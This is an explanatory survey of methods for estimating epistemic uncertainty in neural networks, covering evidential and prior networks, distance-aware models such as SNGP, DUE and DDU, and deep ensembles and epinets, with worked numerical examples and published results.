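Prior networks and evidential networks represent ignorance with a distribution over possible class probabilities, which they output for each input in a single pass. This is usually a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter α_k for each class. The average probability of class k is α_k divided by the sum of all the parameters. The larger the sum, the more tightly the distribution concentrates around that average.

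With two classes, a Dirichlet with parameters (1, 1) makes every bias of a coin equally likely, while one with parameters (50, 50) puts nearly all its weight on biases close to 1/2. Both have mean (0.5, 0.5), but the mutual information is 0.28 bits for the first and 0.007 bits for the second. A Dirichlet can therefore represent the difference between a coin of unknown bias and a fair one. Training a network to output the right parameters is harder.

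Malinin and Gales introduced prior networks in 2018. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) describes training these networks to match two kinds of target. For a training image, the target has a large parameter for the correct class and 1 for the rest. For an outlier image, all the parameters are 1. Like outlier exposure, the method needs a set of outliers.

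Evidential networks, which Sensoy and colleagues proposed the same year, use no outliers. As Yoon and Kim (2024) explain in *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning*, the network computes a non-negative amount of evidence e_k for each class and sets

α_k = 1 + e_k

uncertainty = number of classes / sum of all α_k

With three classes and evidence of (1, 0, 0), the parameters are (2, 1, 1), the probabilities are (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) and the uncertainty is 0.75. With evidence of (27, 0, 0), the probability of the first class rises to 0.93 and the uncertainty falls to 0.1. The loss is the average squared error of the probabilities under the Dirichlet, plus λ times a KL term that pulls the parameters toward 1.

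Both terms of the loss apply only to training inputs, so nothing requires the evidence to be low anywhere else. Yoon and Kim tested this on points in two interlocking crescents, one for each class. The evidential network was unsure mainly along the border between the classes. Elsewhere its uncertainty was low, even on outliers far from both crescents, much like that of an ordinary softmax network.

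### Can a loss teach a network how ignorant it is?

A more basic problem is that training data contain labels but no record of how uncertain a model should be. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) proves that the usual losses do not make up for this missing information.

Consider coin tosses, coded 1 for heads and 0 for tails. A model outputs a distribution over the coin's bias θ, and its loss for a toss y is the squared error averaged over that distribution. This average splits into two parts:

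average of (y − θ)² = (y − mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance only adds to the loss, so the distribution with the lowest loss has none. After one head and one tail, that distribution puts all its probability on the coin being fair. More tosses may change the model's estimate of the bias, but its reported uncertainty is zero after any number of them. The same argument works for any convex loss, including the log score.

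The KL term prevents this by penalizing certainty, but λ determines how much uncertainty the model reports. Bengs and colleagues proved that if λ is too small, the model is still always certain, and if it is too large, the model stays uncertain even with unlimited data. Their proofs don't rule out that values in between might work, though the researchers expect tighter proofs to narrow that range.

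They also simulated the coin with squared error and measured the entropy of the model's distribution over 1,000 possible biases. This entropy can be at most 9.97 bits.

| λ | Fair coin, 10 tosses | Fair coin, 100,000 tosses | 5% heads, 100,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 9.6 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

Uncertainty fell with more tosses, except at the smallest λ. But the remaining uncertainty depended heavily on λ and hardly at all on the coin.

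Shen and colleagues worked out what evidential networks converge to when they use the log score in place of squared error. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the ideal parameters are

α_k = 1 + (1/λ) · (true probability of class k)

With λ = 0.1, the answer for a fair coin is (6, 6). The true probabilities always add up to 1, so the sum of the parameters is the same for every input the training data cover. The evidential formula therefore gives all these inputs the same uncertainty, regardless of the number of training examples.

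*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) used a more concrete standard. Collecting the training data many times and training an ordinary network on each set would give varying predictions for a given input. A model's reported uncertainty should match that variation. The researchers trained an ordinary network on each of 100 simulated datasets, in which inputs ran from 0 to 0.5 and the true chance of a positive label varied between 0.5 and 0.9. They then trained evidential networks on the same problem.

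Networks trained with the averaged loss alone reported almost no uncertainty anywhere. Adding a KL or entropy term widened their uncertainty, but it was still far from the standard, especially between 0.5 and 1, where there was no data. Changing λ by orders of magnitude did not help much. Jürgens and colleagues explain that λ in effect fixes the total amount of uncertainty, which the network divides among its training inputs.

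Some methods average the probabilities and score only the average. Under these methods, the parameters (1, 1) and (50, 50) have the same loss, since both average to (0.5, 0.5). When the researchers trained such a network 40 times on the same data, the parameters varied widely, although adding the extra term reduced the variation considerably.

The size of the reported uncertainty therefore has no fixed meaning, so a user can't read 0.1 as "10% ignorant". Its ranking of inputs can still be useful, because a user can set a threshold by testing it on examples. OOD detection needs only the ranking, which Jürgens and colleagues think probably explains why evidential networks often do well at it. Shen and colleagues similarly describe these networks as OOD detectors with poor uncertainty estimates.

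The designer of a noise contrastive prior also sets the amount of uncertainty by hand, through σ_y. Bengs and colleagues argue that some such choice is unavoidable, because learning epistemic uncertainty appears to require a prior. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, extend the criticism to Bayesian networks and ensembles. For example, if regularization keeps a model from fitting part of a curve, its systematic error there is treated as noise in the data, and its epistemic uncertainty can stay low despite the error.

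## How can a network sense its distance from the training data?

Outlier training makes a network unsure about the kinds of inputs the designer happened to pick. A network that could measure how far an input is from its training data would not need examples of outliers. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, argued that reliable uncertainty requires this ability and proposed a way to add it to existing networks.

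### Why a uniform prediction?

*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest version of the argument, treating prediction as a game against nature. The training data show how inputs and answers are related in one region. Outside it, any relation is consistent with the data, so nature, as the opponent, may choose the one that gives the model the worst score. The minimax strategy is to make predictions for which that worst score is as good as possible.

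Suppose the cat-or-dog classifier gives an unfamiliar input a 90% chance of being a dog. Its Brier score is 0.01 if the correct answer is dog and 0.81 if it is cat, so its worst-case score is 0.81. A 50/50 prediction scores 0.25 either way, which is the best possible worst case. The same reasoning works for K classes. If a prediction gives one class more than 1/K, it must give another less, and it scores worse than the uniform prediction if that other class is correct. Liu and colleagues prove that the uniform prediction is the unique best choice in the worst case for a broad family of scoring rules, which includes the Brier and log scores.

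Inside the training region, the model should keep its learned prediction. The best overall prediction is therefore the mixture that Meinke and colleagues built into their network. It weights the learned prediction by q, the probability that the input comes from the training region, and the uniform prediction by 1 − q.

The result depends on treating nature as an opponent and on the classes being so different that confusing them has serious consequences. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts one type of cancer when the patient has another that needs completely different treatment. The proof also assumes that one of the listed classes is correct. If a cat-or-dog classifier is given an airplane, neither class is correct, so a 50/50 output is useful only as a warning.

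A uniform prediction is too cautious when the unfamiliar input resembles a known class. CIFAR-10 has a class for trucks but none for pickup trucks, and a network that labels a pickup as a truck is nearly right. Covariate shift is similar because the input changes but its class does not, as when a truck is photographed in fog.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a model needs distance awareness, meaning that its uncertainty rises as an input moves away from the training data, but their argument shows only that the model must estimate q. The detector that Meinke and colleagues trained on outlier images estimates q without measuring distance. When no suitable outliers are available for training, distance is a natural substitute, provided it reflects differences that matter for the task.

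### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process with a radial-basis kernel is distance-aware by design. If every output has a prior variance of 1 and the kernel has unit width, the variance that remains after exact observations is

variance at x = 1 − kᵀ K⁻¹ k

Here k lists the similarity exp(−d²/2) between x and each training point, where d is the distance between them. K holds the same similarities between pairs of training points. With a single training point, K is 1 and the formula reduces to 1 − exp(−d²), as in the earlier example.

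The predicted mean also shrinks toward zero with distance. If the observed value is 3, the mean is 2.65 at a distance of 0.5, 1.82 at 1 and 0.41 at 2. When the output is a logit, a mean near zero gives a prediction close to 50/50, as the minimax argument requires.

The variance also rises in gaps between observations. With exact observations at −1 and 1, it is 0 at both points and 0.35 halfway between them. Liu and colleagues define distance awareness using the average distance to the training examples. Here that average is 1 everywhere from −1 to 1, so an uncertainty measure that depended only on it would not rise in the gap. Using the distance to the nearest training point instead avoids this problem.

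Gaussian processes are hard to apply to images for two reasons. Exact computation requires inverting the matrix K, which takes about a thousand times as long with ten times as many training points. Pixel-by-pixel distances between images also mean little, because a photograph shifted slightly to one side can differ from the original at almost every pixel. Researchers have therefore applied Gaussian processes to a network's features, which is called deep kernel learning.

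### Feature collapse

A Gaussian process on top of a network can detect only the differences between inputs that the network's features preserve. In feature collapse, the network maps an unfamiliar input to the same features as a familiar one. For example, if a network trained on dogs maps an airplane to the same features as a dog, the Gaussian process will classify the airplane as a dog with low uncertainty.

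van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, demonstrated it with two classes of points on a plane. An unconstrained network squeezed the whole plane almost onto a single line, and a point far from both classes landed on top of one of them.

Ordinary training lowers a classifier's loss by stretching its features along the directions that separate the known classes. Keeping other differences between inputs doesn't lower the loss, so the network can lose them. Deep kernel learning can also lower its loss by moving features closer together, because the loss contains the penalty log|K + σ²I|, where K is the matrix of similarities between the training points' features and σ² is the noise variance. With two training points and σ² = 0.1, the penalty falls from 0.19 to −1.47 as their similarity rises from 0 to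 0.99.

The remedy is to require that distances between features stay in proportion to distances between inputs. For a network with features h(x), there should be positive constants L₁ and L₂ such that, for any two inputs,

L₁ · d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · d(x, x′)

Mathematicians call this the bi-Lipschitz condition. The lower limit rules out collapse, and the upper limit prevents small changes in the input from causing large changes in the features.

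### SNGP step by step

Liu and colleagues propose the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which changes how the hidden layers are trained and replaces the output layer.

The hidden layers must be residual blocks, which add a correction g(x) to their input instead of replacing it:

output of block = x + g(x)

At every training step, spectral normalization estimates the largest factor by which each weight matrix can stretch a vector, called the matrix's spectral norm. If the norm is above a chosen limit c, the weights are scaled down to bring it to c. Suppose this keeps g from stretching any distance by more than a factor α below 1. If two inputs are a distance d apart, their corrections differ by at most αd, so the block's outputs are between (1 − α)d and (1 + α)d apart.

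The new output layer approximates a Gaussian process with random Fourier features. It passes the hidden features h(x) through D cosine functions:

φ(x) = √(2/D) · cos(W h(x) + b)

The method draws W and b at random once and never trains them. The dot product of φ(x) and φ(x′) is approximately exp(−‖h(x) − h(x′)‖²/2), the radial-basis similarity. This approximation turns the Gaussian process into a linear model with D trainable weights β for each class, and the matrix to invert has D rows no matter how many training examples there are. Liu and colleagues used D = 1,024.

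The network then trains in the usual way. Afterwards a Laplace approximation turns the single set of output weights into a posterior, by fitting a normal distribution centered on the trained values. With two classes, its covariance matrix S satisfies

S⁻¹ = τI + sum over training examples i of p_i(1 − p_i) φ_i φ_iᵀ

where τ sets how strongly the prior holds the weights near zero and p_i is the predicted probability for example i. Each example makes the model more certain in the direction of its own features, and one pass through the data is enough to compute the sum.

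For a new input, the variance of the logit is

variance(x) = φ(x)ᵀ S φ(x)

and the method reports

probabilities = softmax( logits / √(1 + (π/8) · variance) )

Suppose there are two classes and a single logit of 4. With no variance, the confidence is 0.98. A variance of 1 lowers it only to 0.97, and a variance of 10 to 0.86. The formula works like temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each input. Far from the data, the logit should also shrink toward zero, as in the Gaussian process example.

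Liu and colleagues choose the overall scale of the variance by minimizing the log score on held-out data. The scale affects calibration but hardly affects OOD detection, because multiplying every variance by the same number leaves their order unchanged.

### What did SNGP improve?

Liu and colleagues first tested SNGP on two crescent-shaped classes of points. An ensemble of ten ordinary networks reported high uncertainty only near the boundary between the classes and low uncertainty for points far from both. SNGP's uncertainty rose in all directions away from the crescents, much like that of an exact Gaussian process.

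They then trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They also trained BERT, a 2018 language model, on CLINC, a dataset of requests to a chatbot that offers 150 services, and tested whether it could detect requests outside those services. All results are averages over ten runs. "GP layer only" means SNGP without spectral normalization.

| Test | Standard network | GP layer only | SNGP | Ensemble of ten |
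|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 95.8% | 95.8% | 95.7% | 96.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ECE | 0.028 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.011 |
| CIFAR-10, AUROC for house numbers | 0.946 | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.947 |
| CIFAR-10, AUROC for CIFAR-100 | 0.893 | 0.902 | 0.902 | 0.914 |
| CIFAR-100, ECE | 0.107 | 0.034 | 0.030 | 0.041 |
| CIFAR-100, AUROC for house numbers | 0.799 | 0.835 | 0.846 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-100, AUROC for CIFAR-10 | 0.795 | 0.797 | 0.798 | 0.814 |
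| ImageNet, accuracy | 76.2% | 76.0% | 76.1% | 77.9% |
| ImageNet, ECE | 0.032 | 0.017 | 0.013 | 0.017 |
| CLINC, accuracy | 96.5% | 95.9% | 96.6% | 97.5% |
| CLINC, AUROC for uncovered requests | 0.897 | 0.941 | 0.969 | 0.964 |

SNGP was better calibrated than the standard network on all three image datasets and almost as accurate. Using a single network, it also detected house numbers better than the ten-network ensemble did. On the near-OOD pairs, it improved on the standard network only slightly for CIFAR-10 and hardly at all for CIFAR-100, and the ensemble did better on both. The ImageNet experiments measured accuracy and calibration but not OOD detection.

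On images, most of the improvement came from the new output layer. Adding spectral normalization barely changed the CIFAR-10 results, which is surprising if feature collapse is the main obstacle. The effect may have been small because the standard network in these tests already has residual connections, which carry the input forward and make collapse less likely. Spectral normalization helped more on CLINC, where it raised the AUROC from 0.941 to 0.969.

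In a harder test, Liu and colleagues trained models on DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria and tested them on 60 classes discovered later. SNGP raised the AUROC for detecting the new classes from 0.640 to 0.672, about the same as an ensemble (0.671). This is still weak detection, and 60–80% of real sequences may come from unknown classes.

### How strong is the guarantee?

Liu and colleagues cite a proof that residual blocks with a small enough α preserve distances. The limits for each block multiply, so for B blocks

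L₁ = (1 − α)^B and L₂ = (1 + α)^B

With ten blocks and α = 0.5, L₁ is about 0.001 and L₂ is about 58. Two pairs of inputs that are equally far apart could therefore have feature distances that differ by a factor of 59,000 without violating the guarantee. With α = 0.1, L₁ and L₂ are about 0.35 and 2.6, which is a much more useful range, but each block can then do little more than copy its input. Liu and colleagues say that too strict a limit restricts what the network can learn.

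At α = 1 the lower limit is zero. For example, the correction g(x) = −x does not increase the distance between any two inputs, yet x + g(x) is 0 for every input, so all inputs collapse to the same point. Researchers choose the limit c by checking validation performance. Van Amersfoort and colleagues set it to 3, the lowest value that did not noticeably reduce accuracy, but the proof does not cover a network with that setting.

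The proof also requires the features to have as many dimensions as the input. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, while the network that van Amersfoort and colleagues used has 640 features. Any continuous function from 3,072 dimensions to 640 gives some different images the same features. Both research teams acknowledge that the guarantee no longer holds when the number of dimensions is reduced this way.

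SNGP also does not constrain batch normalization layers, which rescale a network's features during training. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found that in trained networks these layers could stretch distances by a factor of up to about 12. Their method constrains these layers too.

Even a perfect guarantee would apply to distances between raw inputs, which may not match differences in meaning. Adding the word "not" barely changes the text of a sentence but can reverse what it says. Liu and colleagues show that the limits still hold for a more meaningful distance, but become looser in proportion to the mismatch between that distance and the raw one. They also note that spectral normalization treats all directions alike, whereas data augmentation can teach a network which changes matter. For example, training on rotated copies of an image teaches it to ignore rotation. When they added augmentation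 on CIFAR-10, full SNGP detected house numbers no better than the new output layer alone (AUROC 0.976 versus 0.978).

So the evidence for these methods comes from experiments, not from the proof.

### Other ways to measure distance

Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), from 2020, learns one center per class in feature space and measures an input's distance to the nearest center. To prevent collapse, it uses a gradient penalty, which pushes the network's sensitivity to changes in each training input toward a fixed value. The penalty is a soft constraint, and training can be unstable. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, DUQ failed to converge on CIFAR-100. DUQ also doesn't separate noise from lack of data, since an ambiguous image halfway between two centers is far from both, as an unfamiliar image would be.

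Deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE), by van Amersfoort and colleagues, keeps spectral normalization but replaces SNGP's random features, which have a serious flaw. They feed a linear model with a fixed number of weights, and enough data removes the uncertainty about all of those weights, even if none of the data lie near the input in question. The researchers demonstrated this on a curve with a gap in the training data. With 1,000 training points, SNGP's uncertainty was high in the gap, but with a million it was as low there as on the data.

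DUE instead summarizes the training set with a few inducing points, artificial data points whose positions it learns. The output layer is a true Gaussian process on those points, so its variance away from them does not vanish as the dataset grows. In the same experiment, its uncertainty in the gap was similar for both dataset sizes. Ten inducing points were enough for CIFAR-10, and training took about 3% longer than for a standard network.

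Unlike DUQ, DUE can also predict numbers. Van Amersfoort and colleagues used it to estimate how much individual infants would benefit from a health program, based on about 750 records. When they set aside the 10% of cases with the most uncertain estimates, the average error on the rest was 0.48, compared with 0.91 when they set aside 10% at random. For an ensemble of five networks, the corresponding errors were 0.76 and 1.14.

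*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (DDU) uses a simpler method. It trains an ordinary softmax classifier with residual blocks and spectral normalization, then fits a normal distribution to each class by computing the mean and covariance of its features. The weighted sum of these distributions gives a density for any new input. A low density indicates little training data near the input, while the entropy of the softmax output measures noise. DDU separates label prediction from density estimation because one set of normal distributions generally cannot be optimal for both.

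The table compares the methods on telling CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, using results from two papers.

| Method | Measure of distance | Protection against collapse | AUROC, van Amersfoort and colleagues | AUROC, *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | None | None | 0.932 | 0.944 |
| DUQ | Nearest class center | Gradient penalty | 0.940 | 0.937 |
| SNGP | Gaussian process, random features | Spectral normalization | 0.940 | 0.940 |
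| DUE | Gaussian process, inducing points | Spectral normalization | 0.958 | – |
| DDU | Density of features | Spectral normalization | – | 0.979 |
| Ensemble of five | None | None | 0.967 | 0.977 |

SNGP's advantage over a standard network is smaller here than in its own paper, and it disappears in the last column. The standard network's score differs by 0.012 between the two papers, which is as large as some of the gaps between methods. DDU has a clearer lead over the other single networks and roughly matches an ensemble that needs five times the computation.

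DDU also did well when the task required distinguishing ambiguity in the data from the model's lack of knowledge. In one experiment, each model selected which images to have labeled from a pool of handwritten digits with 60 ambiguous images for every clear one. With 240 labels, DDU reached 70% accuracy. A standard network that selected images by softmax entropy never got above about 50%, since ambiguous digits have high entropy but are of little use for training.

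DDU was much weaker on ImageNet-O, a harder set of photographs that ImageNet classifiers tend to mistake for familiar objects. Its AUROC was 0.59 with one residual network and 0.63 with a wider one, compared with about 0.51 and 0.50 for softmax entropy. With VGG-16, which has no residual connections, DDU's AUROC was only 0.52.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues reported a much larger effect of preventing collapse. The AUROC for house numbers rose from 0.498, no better than guessing, to 0.959 for one deep kernel method, and from 0.876 to 0.958 for another. However, the unconstrained versions used a VGG network and the constrained ones used a residual network, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from spectral normalization.

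### Reading an earlier layer

All these methods require a specially trained network. Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025) instead look for a layer of an existing network where the features have not yet collapsed (*Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*).

One method chooses which layer's features to use by computing two numbers for each layer. The first is the share of the total variation in the features that lies within classes. When this share is near zero, images of the same class, such as dogs, have almost the same features, and the researchers treat a layer below 0.2 as collapsed. The second is the accuracy of assigning each image to the class whose average features are nearest. They select the most accurate layer that has not collapsed, compress its features and fit a model like DDU's to them, without changing the original network.

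The method worked on VGG-16, where DDU had struggled. For a network trained on clear and ambiguous digits, it raised the AUROC for detecting pictures of clothing from 0.93 to 1.00. With a residual network, the AUROC was 0.99 before and after. On CIFAR-10, the method lowered the ECE from 0.023 to 0.005 and accuracy from 96.0% to 95.8%. Retraining with spectral normalization left the ECE at 0.022.

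These datasets are small, and digits are easy to tell from clothing. The selection rule is also indirect. It measures whether familiar images of the same class keep different features, but the danger is that an unfamiliar image will share features with a familiar one.

### Bounds on the worst error

Another line of work replaces probabilities with a limit on how wrong a prediction can be. Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh (2025), in *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*, start from the assumption that neither the true function nor the network changes by more than L per unit of distance. If the nearest training point is a distance d away and the network's error there is at most ε, then

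error at x ≤ 2Ld + ε

because the true function and the network can each drift by Ld in opposite directions. With L = 3, d = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 3.1. It grows with distance by construction.

This limit is usually far too loose to be useful. The researchers tighten it with a network that ends in splines, smooth curves made of polynomial pieces joined at points called knots. They place the knots at training inputs, where the error is known, and use a classical formula to limit how far the curve can deviate between them. On real-estate prices, the true value never fell outside the limits. In a simulation of agents that had to avoid one another, the method reduced the collision rate from 1.8% to 1.1%.

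The guarantee depends on L, which the user must know in advance. If the true function changes faster than L, its value can fall outside the limits. The researchers check distance awareness at sampled test points but do not prove that it holds everywhere.

An earlier version of the method, in which every layer consists of splines, has a flaw in more than one dimension because it handles each coordinate of the input separately, as Ataei, Khojasteh and Dhiman (2026) explain in *Draining Fictitious Knots*. Suppose the knots are at (−1, 0) and (1, 2). The first coordinate then has knots at −1 and 1, and the second at 0 and 2. The first layer's error limit is zero wherever both coordinates match a knot, which includes (−1, 2) and (1, 0), where there are no data. The researchers call these points fictitious knots.

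With m knots in n dimensions there are mⁿ such points, and only m of them are real. Five knots give 25 points in two dimensions and almost 10 million in ten. The method can therefore report near-zero uncertainty far from any data.

The repair, called drainage, uses a term that is zero at the real knots and increases with distance from the nearest one. The researchers prove that this restores distance awareness if the term is strong enough. They also sampled test points and checked whether uncertainty rose in the direction away from the nearest real knot. It rose at about 85% of the points without the repair and at 98–99% with it, both on a two-dimensional problem and on face data with 100 dimensions. The original method passed the check so often because the regions around fictitious knots are small. The analysis covers only the first layer, so how the flaw develops through deeper layers is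 still unknown.

This check uses straight-line distance between inputs, so it doesn't rely on features that may have collapsed. But for photographs, it brings back the problem that pixel distances mean little.

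## When does disagreement in an ensemble reveal missing data?

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed training the same network several times and treating disagreement among the resulting models as a sign of uncertainty. This method, called a deep ensemble, doesn't need outlier images, a measure of distance or special layers.

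### The recipe

The default ensemble has five networks. Each starts from its own random weights, goes through the training examples in its own random order, and is trained on a proper scoring rule, such as the log score. To classify an input, the ensemble averages the members' probabilities. To predict a number, each member outputs a mean and a noise variance, and the ensemble averages the means. By the law of total variance, the variance of the members' means is the epistemic part of the total variance. The table shows this part as a standard deviation for two inputs.

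| Input | Predictions of the five members | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.06 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.5, 3.1, 1.2, 4.0, 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.26 |

Near the familiar input, the loss penalized every member for missing the labels, so all five predictions ended up close to 2.0. Far from the data, many different functions fit the training set equally well, and the random initialization influences which one a network learns.

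Older ensemble methods often create variety by bagging, which means training each member on a random sample of the training set, drawn with replacement. Such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their results worse, and that randomizing the initial weights and the order of the training data gave enough variety.

They also trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on images of letters. The entropy of the averaged prediction on letters rose as they added networks. The networks agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

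### Why members can agree where there are no data

Ensemble members can begin training with different starting parameters and still learn the same function. If each member is a straight line fitted by least squares to the same points, they all end at the same line and agree at any distance from the data. Neural networks can end training at many different functions, but the members of an ensemble share an architecture, a training set and a training procedure, so they may extrapolate in the same way.

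*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which covers networks that stand in for engineering simulations, notes that measuring disagreement doesn't explicitly compare a new input with the training inputs. Users therefore have to test whether the ensemble members actually disagree on unfamiliar inputs.

Ensemble members sometimes agree even where they lack data. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) examined networks that make predictions about connected items, such as sensors along a road. Separately trained members learned very similar functions and kept agreeing under covariate shift, even though their errors grew. The ensemble improved the log score by less than 3% under this shift. On one dataset, a Gaussian process reported much more epistemic uncertainty and scored better as a result.

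### Adding a fixed random function

*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) studies agents, which are programs that learn by acting and receiving rewards. If an agent has never received a reward, every member of the ensemble it trains may predict zero reward everywhere, including in places the agent has never visited. The agent then has no reason to explore those places.

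Their remedy builds each member k as follows:

1. Draw a random network p_k and freeze its weights.
2. Make a perturbed copy of the training data, for example by adding noise to the labels.
3. Train a second network f_k so that the sum f_k + p_k fits this copy.
4. Use the sum as the member's prediction.

For example, two members might receive a familiar input with the label 0. If their frozen networks output 0.8 and −0.5, their trained networks learn to output about −0.8 and 0.5, so both sums are close to 0. At an unfamiliar input, the frozen networks might output 1.5 and −1.1. The trained networks have not learned to cancel these values, so the sums will probably differ. The sums could still match if the trained networks happened to generalize in a way that offset the difference between the frozen outputs.

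For linear models with normally distributed noise, the procedure makes each member an exact draw from the true posterior. This is easy to check with one weight. Suppose y = θx plus noise of variance 1, the prior for θ is Normal(0, 1), and the only observation is y = 2 at x = 1. Bayes' rule gives a posterior with mean 1 and variance 0.5.

The procedure draws a prior weight θ̃ and a noisy label ỹ = 2 + ε, then finds the trainable weight θ that minimizes

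(ỹ − θ̃ − θ)² + θ²

The solution is θ = (ỹ − θ̃)/2, so the member's total weight is (ỹ + θ̃)/2. Its mean is (2 + 0)/2 = 1 and its variance is (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5, as required, though no such proof exists for deep networks. In this example, the variance of the prediction at x is 0.5x², which grows with distance from zero.

The main experiment was a game on an N-by-N grid. The agent drops one row per step and can move left or right. Every step to the right incurs a small penalty, and the only reward comes from moving right every time. An agent that explores at random needs on the order of 2^N attempts. Osband and colleagues compared ensembles of 20 on grids of up to 60 by 60, and only the version with frozen networks worked on large grids. The number of attempts it needed grew roughly as N³. Penalizing weights for moving away from their random starting values, a more obvious way to keep members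 different, worked much less well.

These experiments measured exploration, not the detection of unfamiliar inputs. The designer also has to choose the scale of the frozen networks, much as one has to choose σ_y for a noise contrastive prior.

### Epinets

Training five or more large networks is expensive. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, imitated an ensemble with a small addition to a single network, which they called an epinet. The combined model computes its logits as

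logits(x, z) = base network(x) + learned part(features of x, z) + frozen part(x, z)

The index z is a list of random numbers, and each draw of z acts as one ensemble member. If the output changes a lot with z, the model's epistemic uncertainty is high. The frozen part serves the same purpose as p_k above.

The base network can be an existing one. It runs once per input, and only the small added parts run again for each z. In the image networks described in *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022), these parts are several orders of magnitude smaller than the base network, so averaging over 1,000 draws of z is practical.

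Osband, Wen and colleagues judged their models mainly on joint predictions, which give probabilities for several labels at once. Suppose two people each label the same drawing as a rabbit or a duck, and the model gives each label a probability of 0.5. If the drawing is ambiguous, each of the four pairs of labels should have a probability of 0.25. If the drawing is clear but the model hasn't learned which animal it shows, "both rabbit" and "both duck" should each have 0.5. An ordinary network multiplies its separate predictions, so it gives 0.25 to every pair in both cases. When the drawing is clear, its log loss is therefore 2 bits, compared with 1 bit for a model that gives 0.5 to each matching pair.

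On ImageNet, a network with an epinet had a better joint log score than an ensemble of 100 networks, although it had fewer parameters than two of those networks combined. Adding the epinet barely changed accuracy or the log score on single images. These results are strong evidence that epinets separate noise from ignorance with relatively few parameters, but they don't show that epinets detect OOD inputs. Feature collapse could affect the epinet's learned part, because it takes the base network's last hidden layer as input. The frozen part used on ImageNet may reduce this problem, because it includes small networks that take the image directly as input.

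Researchers still use the method. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, uses an epinet to generate a range of plausible value estimates for an agent that learns from recorded data.

### Would one larger network do as well?

Ensembles are more accurate than their members, so their better uncertainty estimates might come from accuracy rather than disagreement. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested this with a split related to the Brier score:

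uncertainty of the average = variance between members + average uncertainty of the members

Here the uncertainty of a prediction is 1 − Σ p_k². If two members predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), their average prediction has a total uncertainty of 0.42, of which 0.08 is variance between the members.

The variance was higher on shifted images than on ordinary ones, but each member was also less certain on shifted images. When Abe and colleagues compared ordinary and shifted images on which the members were equally uncertain on average, the variance was nearly the same. This held for ten kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. Disagreement therefore gave little warning of a shift beyond what the members' own probabilities gave.

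They then compared an ensemble of four networks with one wider network that had nearly the same Brier score. For each image, they measured how much the ensemble and the wider network each improved on a single small network. The two sets of improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images and 0.76 on a newer collection of similar photographs. Two comparable ensembles would correlate about as strongly. Combining different architectures didn't make ensembles any more robust than their ordinary accuracy would predict.

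Abe and colleagues still regard ensembles as a reliable way to improve a network, and they note that training a single network to match an ensemble can be hard. They found no reasons beyond these practical ones to prefer an ensemble.

However, all their shifted images belonged to classes the networks had learned. Recognizing that an image belongs to an unfamiliar class, such as an airplane shown to a cat-or-dog classifier, is a different problem. The 2026 benchmark by Hofman and colleagues found a clear advantage for ensembles on far-OOD images, but it didn't compare them with a larger single network chosen to match their accuracy, so it doesn't settle the question either.

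The epinet experiments give a better reason to keep several models. Making one network larger helped more on single images than adding members to an ensemble, which agrees with Abe and colleagues, but adding members helped more on joint predictions. A larger ordinary network still makes joint predictions by multiplying its separate ones, so it can't represent the difference between an ambiguous drawing and one it hasn't learned to recognize.

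Some systems that use ensembles discard this information. In *DEGRE* (2026), Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues trained a small network to decide which medical images an ensemble should refer to an expert. They report that it reduced a measure of error across rejection rates by 68% on average, compared with a standard ensemble. One of the network's two inputs is labelled "disagreement", but it is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is also high when the members agree that the outcome is random. The gain is therefore not evidence that disagreement itself helps.

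### Does disagreement shrink as networks grow?

*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) starts with a case that can be proved. If we divide many networks into groups and average the predictions within each group, the disagreement between groups tends to zero as the groups get larger, because their averages all approach the same value. If single members have a spread of 1.26, as in the earlier example, the averages of independent groups of four have a spread of about 0.63, and those of groups of 16 about 0.32.

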